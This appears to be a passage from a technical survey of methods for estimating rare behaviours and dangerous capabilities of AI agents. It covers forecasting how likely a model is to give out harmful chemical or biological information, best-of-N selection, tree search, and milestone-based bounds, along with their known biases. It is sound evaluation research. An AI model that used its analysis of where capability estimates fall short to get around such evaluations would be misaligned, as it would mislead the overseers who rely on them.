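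The researchers tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Claude models and their base versions. They used 100 to 1,000 inputs to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 inputs. Forecasts based on the ten largest values were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted one curve to all the inputs was less accurate and underestimated the risk 72% of the time. The average error of the ten-value method was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of its misses must have been very large. To save compute, the researchers mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword instead of judging complete replies.

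The ten inputs have to be the riskiest in a random sample, not ten messages found by a search, because the forecast depends on knowing what fraction of all messages are at least as risky. The sample also has to contain some sign of the risk. If none of the sampled messages mentions the discontinued gift card, the forecast extrapolates from the small risks of ordinary messages and misses an input that causes the failure every time.

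## Tree search and prepared states in capability tests

In a capability test, the rare behaviour is a success, and an evaluator who searches for it can end up supplying part of the answer. Suppose the shop's owner wants to know whether the agent can repair a fault in the shop's stock-keeping software. The agent might succeed alone, submitting a working repair in 2% of runs. It might succeed with the help of a program that the shop could also use, which collects 50 attempts, runs the shop's tests on each and submits one that passes. This search would find a repair about 64% of the time. Or the agent might succeed only when an evaluator who already knows the repair picks the steps that lead to it.

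All three can end in the same working code, so the evaluator has to report who selected the steps and what they knew.

### Selection with the answer in hand

In best-of-N selection, the agent proposes N versions of its next step, and a person or a program keeps one. Each choice supplies at most log₂ N bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely. One choice among eight supplies up to 3 bits, and three such choices supply up to 9, enough to single out one possibility in 512.

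An evaluator who chooses among a program's outputs can supply the whole solution to a task. For example, a lock might have a three-digit code in which each digit is between 1 and 8. A program that knows nothing about the code can list all eight digits at each step, and an evaluator who knows the code can open the lock by picking the right digit each time. There are 512 possible codes, so identifying the right one takes nine bits of information, all of which came from the evaluator's three choices.

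Selection also has a limit. The evaluator can only pick steps that the agent sampled, so choosing from N independent samples makes any given step at most N times as likely. Over s choices,

chance of success with selection ≤ N^s × chance of success alone

If an evaluator chooses among eight options three times per test and succeeds in half of a long series of tests, the agent alone must succeed at least once in 1,024 runs on average. With 30 such choices per test, the guaranteed minimum falls below one success in 10^27 runs, which is too low to be useful for assessing the agent.

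The actual help may be much smaller than the maximum. If six of the eight options would work, picking one of them takes log₂(8/6), or about 0.4 bits, and the agent would pass that step without help 75% of the time. Evaluators should therefore record both the number of options and how many of them would have worked.

Selection is a legitimate part of the test if a user would have the same information. The shop, for example, can get as much guidance from its own tests as the evaluator can. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, treats best-of-N as one of many ways to elicit performance. It quotes results for AlphaCode, an early programming system, whose accuracy rose from close to 0% with no retries to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. It also quotes a finding that common ways of choosing an answer without an automatic check, such as majority voting,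 stop improving after several hundred samples.

### Search as part of the agent

Scaffolding is the software that prompts a model, runs its tools and returns the results. It includes any tree search that a user could run. METR (2024) recommends that evaluators test the highest-performing version of the scaffolding, and lists extra computation for choosing better actions as one possible improvement. An evaluator who leaves out a useful search may therefore underestimate what users can achieve.

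Koh and colleagues built an early search of this kind for web agents. At each page, the agent's model generates 20 outputs, and the program keeps the five most frequent actions. It carries out each action in the browser and runs a best-first search over the resulting pages. A model given a second prompt scores each page by reading the task and the screenshots so far and estimating, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to the goal. The search stops when a score passes a threshold or after 20 pages, and the program then returns to the best page found.

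To save time, the program gives each new page its parent's score until it selects that page. The scoring model receives only the agent's observations, not the site's database or the correct answer, so a user could run the same search on any site where the agent can go back.

On VisualWebArena, a set of 910 tasks on simulated shopping, classified-advertising and forum sites, the search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% and Llama-3-70B's from 7.6% to 16.7%. GPT-4o with search and at most five actions also did better than GPT-4o with up to 30 actions but no search, which solved 19.8% of the tasks. On WebArena, a similar set without the emphasis on images, GPT-4o with search solved 19.2%, a relative gain of 28% over GPT-4o without search.

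*SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2025) applies Monte Carlo tree search to software repair. One model proposes actions such as searching the code or editing a file. A second model rates the result and writes an explanation, which the first model reads if the search returns to the previous step. Without these explanations, the agent often repeated nearly the same action. The selection rule is UCT with a bonus for early steps and a penalty for late ones. After at most 100 iterations, several copies of a model debate up to five finished repairs, and a judge model picks one.

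The researchers tested the system on 300 real programming problems from SWE-bench Lite. The agent could run the tests already in each project but not the hidden tests used to judge whether a repair was correct.

| Model | Base agent | SWE-Search, repair chosen by the system | SWE-Search, any of five attempts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 31.0% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.0% | 17.0% | 22.3% |
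| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.0% | 24.7% | 25.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.3% | 21.0% | 23.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.6% | 17.7% | 22.3% |

The average gain over the base agent is 5 percentage points. Antoniades and colleagues report a relative improvement of 23%, but they divide each gain by the score with search. Dividing by the base agent's score, as is usual, gives about 30%. They also give two figures for Llama with search, 17.7% and 21.0%.

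The last column gives the success rate if the selector always picked a repair that passes the hidden tests when one was available. For GPT-4o-mini, perfect selection would add 5.3 points, more than the 4 points that the search added. An evaluator who reported 22.3% as the result of search would be crediting the model with selections that require the hidden test results.

Some of these gains could be noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that the score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. SWE-Search's gains range from 4.0 to 6.7 points, or 12 to 20 problems out of 300. But all five models improved, which would be unlikely if the search had no effect.

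Neither main comparison gives the agent without search the same amount of computation as the agent with search. Suppose a single run costs $1 and succeeds 10% of the time, while a search costs $8 and succeeds 40% of the time. Eight separate runs also cost $8, and at least one succeeds 57% of the time. The separate runs are therefore better if the user can check which ones succeeded. Otherwise the user has to pick one of the eight at random, which still succeeds only 10% of the time, and the search is better.

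*Best-of-Q* (2026) provides newer evidence from agents that work from images and use a value estimate to rank candidate actions at each step. With one try, these agents succeeded about as often as ordinary agents did with two, and their results varied less. If a success on either try counts, the ordinary agents' score depends on someone being able to recognise the successful try, while the ranking agents need no such check. However, ranking actions also takes computation, so the comparison doesn't hold total computation equal. It also doesn't settle whether tree search is worth the extra computation for current reasoning models, which can already try and abandon several approaches within one run.

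A single score can't show which of two methods is better, because their ranking may change with the amount of computation used. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting capability across a range of computation and describing the test procedure in full. It also warns that a score that stops rising may reflect a limit in the procedure rather than in the model. A fixed list of candidate repairs would be one such limit.

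METR adds that a fixed budget for each task is a different test from an average budget that a system can distribute by difficulty. A tree search over many tasks could stop early on the easy ones and use the remaining budget on the hard ones, so the evaluator should report the total cost.

### Multiplying success rates from prepared states

If the agent never completes a task, even with search, an evaluator can test parts of it separately. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They divide a task into milestones that the agent must pass in order. For each milestone, they prepare a state in which the earlier ones are complete, start the agent there, and measure how often it passes. The estimated success rate for the whole task is the product of these rates, as in multilevel splitting.

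Splitting continues from states the agent reached itself. The milestone method can instead start from a human-written solution, so evaluators can test the third milestone even if the agent never passes the first.

*SUPER* (2024), a benchmark in which agents set up and run code from research papers, uses prepared states in a similar way. It first runs an expert's earlier steps, and the agent must then solve the next part of the problem. This tests whether the agent can do that part, but not whether it could have reached it on its own.

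Phuong and colleagues' "Implement paper" task had four milestones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. From these forty failures per model, Phuong and colleagues calculated an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that a complete run succeeds.

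The published bound comes from a Bayesian calculation, which combines the test results with an assumption made beforehand, in this case that every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely at each milestone. After ten failures, the average plausible rate for one milestone is 1/12, and multiplying four such averages gives about 1 in 20,700. The published bound is higher because it must exceed 97.5% of the plausible success rates for the whole task.

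Reaching the same bound without milestones would take about 10,000 complete runs with no successes. Forty partial runs are enough only because the method multiplies four small rates. If the agent can skip a milestone or finish the task another way, the product leaves out some of the agent's successes.

### How the estimates compare with real success rates

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the milestone method on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could sometimes complete. The tasks involved programming, logic and mathematics, and each step depended on the one before, which should suit the method. For each task, they ran the agent 100 times from start to finish and 100 times per milestone, starting later milestones from randomly chosen runs that had passed the previous milestone.

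They graded the complete runs in two ways. Under strict grading, a run counted only if the agent submitted the correct result for every milestone in the right order. Under outcome grading, only the final answer mattered. The milestone estimates matched the strict results well, with the measured rate outside the 97.5% interval for one of the ten tasks. With outcome grading, the measured rate was outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method's average estimate was too low for all ten. The table shows half of the tasks.

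| Task | Milestones | Milestone estimate | Success, strict grading | Success, final answer only | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 39.2% | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 55.6% | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 24.8% | 27% | 29% | 1.7% |
| Double then double | 8 | 95.2% | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

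Underestimating a dangerous capability is a more serious error than overestimating it. The milestone product leaves out runs in which an agent misses an intermediate submission or does the steps in another order but still produces the right final answer. Højmark and colleagues expect this problem to grow in realistic tasks because, for example, a programmer fixing several bugs can often start with any of them. Most tasks in their experiment had moderate or high success rates, so the results are weaker evidence of how large the error would be for very rare successes.

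The milestone method reduces random error. Højmark and colleagues prove that if the milestones are necessary and their estimates are independent, the product of those estimates has no more variance than an estimate from complete runs, when each milestone gets as many samples as there are complete runs. More samples would make the result more precise but would not correct the bias.

The last column of the table comes from expert best-of-N, which Phuong and colleagues use when an agent fails a milestone. At each step, the agent proposes several options, and the program sorts them from most to least probable. An expert goes down the list and takes the first option that seems to make progress. If that is option i, the method counts the expert's help as

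log₂(i · (i + 1)) bits

and multiplies the estimated success rate by 1 / (i · (i + 1)). Taking the first option costs 1 bit and halves the estimate. Taking the third costs about 3.6 bits and divides the estimate by 12.

Most of the problem comes from the penalty for choosing the first option. This choice halves the estimate even when every option on the list would work and the expert contributes nothing. For example, the agent almost always succeeds at the "double then double" task, in which it submits the number 1, doubles it, submits the result and so on. Yet eight choices of the first option would give an estimate of 1/2⁸, or 0.4%, which is the figure in the table.

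Expert best-of-N underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks, and its estimates showed little relation to the real rates. Højmark and colleagues argue that no conversion from bits to success rates could fix this. An evaluator can add trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", until the task takes as many bits as a hard one. The two tasks then have the same score but very different success rates.

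Importance sampling suggests a better correction, which compares how likely a step is with and without the expert. If 12 of 16 independently sampled options would work, a reasonable estimate of the agent's chance of choosing a working option without help is 12/16, wherever the expert's choice was in the list. But the expert would have to judge all 16 options at every step, and an option that looks useless might still lead to a solution later.

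### What forty failures imply about repeated attempts

The bound of 1 in 2,700 applies to one complete run. A user can try again after a failure, and the risk then depends on how much progress each failure erases. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analyse this with a chain of k milestones and a limit of B attempts, where each attempt is one try at one milestone.

If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs k successes in a row to finish. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a given series of k attempts all succeed with probability p^k. In B attempts there are about B places where such a series could end, so the chance of finishing is about B · p^k.

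If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the k successes can fall anywhere among the B attempts. There are about B^k / k! ways to place them, so the chance of finishing is about (Bp)^k / k!. These approximations hold when B is large, p is small and the expected number of successful attempts, Bp, is well below one. The table applies them to a task with four milestones, a success rate of 0.001 per attempt and a budget of 100 attempts.

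| Progress that survives a failure | Approximate chance of finishing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | B · p⁴ | 1 in 10 billion |
| The first two milestones, once both are passed | B² · p⁴ / 2 | 1 in 200 million |
| Every milestone | (Bp)⁴ / 24 | 1 in 240,000 |

Saving progress at every milestone makes success about 42,000 times more likely. (An exact calculation for the last row gives about 1 in 275,000.) Doubling the budget to 200 attempts doubles the chance of success if every failure erases all progress, but multiplies it by about 16 if the agent keeps all its progress. A tree search has the same advantage when it resumes from saved prefixes.

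Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues then use the forty failures on "Implement paper" to work out how many attempts can be made while keeping the chance of completing the task at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. They consider all combinations of the four milestone success rates that would produce forty failures at least 2.5% of the time. Among these, the product of the four rates is highest when each is about 8.8%, which gives a chance of about 1 in 16,600 of passing four milestones in a row.

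If every failure erases all progress, a budget of B attempts has B − 3 places where four successes in a row could end. A budget of 169 attempts has 166 such places, which gives an estimated risk of 166/16,600, or 1%. This calculation slightly overstates the risk, and a computer-assisted proof raises the limit to 185 attempts.

If the agent keeps its progress, it needs four successes, on any of its attempts. At a success rate of 8.8%, the chance of at least four is about 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. The same forty failures therefore cover only ten attempts.

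The difference grows with the budget. To show that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finishing a four-milestone task within a million attempts, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failures and no successes if each failure erases all progress. If the agent keeps its progress, the evaluator would need about 16 million failures and no successes.

Some computer-use systems already save progress in this way. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a search that saves the workspace and the agent's context whenever an attempt passes a milestone, then starts the next attempts from there. In its example, the milestones are updating a record, preparing a report and exporting it as a searchable PDF. A final check covers the requirements of the whole task, because a later step can undo an earlier one. The system produces training demonstrations, not evaluation results, but it shows that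 saving milestones is practical for some office tasks. Ten attempts is the relevant limit for tasks that allow progress to be saved. A task where a website locks the agent out after every failure is closer to one where progress can't be saved.

Partial saving also affects where to test. If the agent can save its work after only some milestones, the longest stretch between save points is the hardest to complete. Given enough attempts, the agent will almost certainly get through the short stretches, so further failures there are weak evidence about the overall risk. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that, for rare risks, it is most efficient to spread tests equally over the milestones in stretches the agent is still unlikely to complete, and to run almost none elsewhere.

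### Whether prepared states resemble the agent's own

These limits depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which the tests don't check. The assumption is that, whatever has happened earlier in an attempt, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than it was from the prepared state.

The assumption would fail if an agent that reaches a milestone by itself is more likely to complete the remaining steps than one that starts there. The first agent may have written useful notes or worked out how the software behaves, while the prepared state contains only an expert's finished files. In the worst case, an agent that reaches the first milestone by itself always completes the rest. The thirty runs from later milestones would then provide no evidence about the overall risk, leaving only the ten from the real start. After ten failures in ten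 runs, the success rate could still be as high as 31% at the same confidence level, about 800 times the published bound.

However, an expert's work is often cleaner than the agent's own. If that makes the next milestone easier, the measured success rate is too high for the agent's usual states, and the bound errs on the safe side. In the "agent script" task, for example, only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions, and continuing from them gave an overall estimate of 0.1%. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%. The measured rate under strict grading was 1%, but this was based on a single success in 100 runs.

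The human-written state made the task easier in that case, but the researchers also saw such states lower an agent's performance. The inserted work may use a method that the agent wouldn't choose, and a model can respond differently to text it didn't write.

A single prepared state is also only one of the situations an agent might reach. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of the same coding task often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens and then use different strategies. Running an agent ten times from one expert's solution therefore measures only its chances after that solution. Preparing several states from different people or models would show whether the choice of state affects the result, though all of them could still differ from the agent's own work.

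Attempts may also succeed or fail together. Suppose a hidden website setting makes every attempt succeed in 1% of campaigns and fail in the rest. With two milestones, saved progress and two attempts, the agent finishes in 1% of campaigns, but multiplying the average success rates for the two milestones gives 0.01%. An agent that learns from its failures causes a similar problem, because its later attempts are more likely to succeed than the ones in the test.

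An evaluator can check the assumption directly when the agent sometimes passes a milestone. The evaluator saves a random sample of the states the agent reached, runs the agent from those states and from the prepared ones, and compares the success rates at the next milestone. With forty failures and no successes, the evaluator has no such states to compare. The evaluator could run the agent on the first milestone many more times, or use a search that a user could also run, until the agent passes it. If that doesn't work, an easier version of the task can show whether prepared states tend to help or hinder the agent, but the result may not carry over to the original task.
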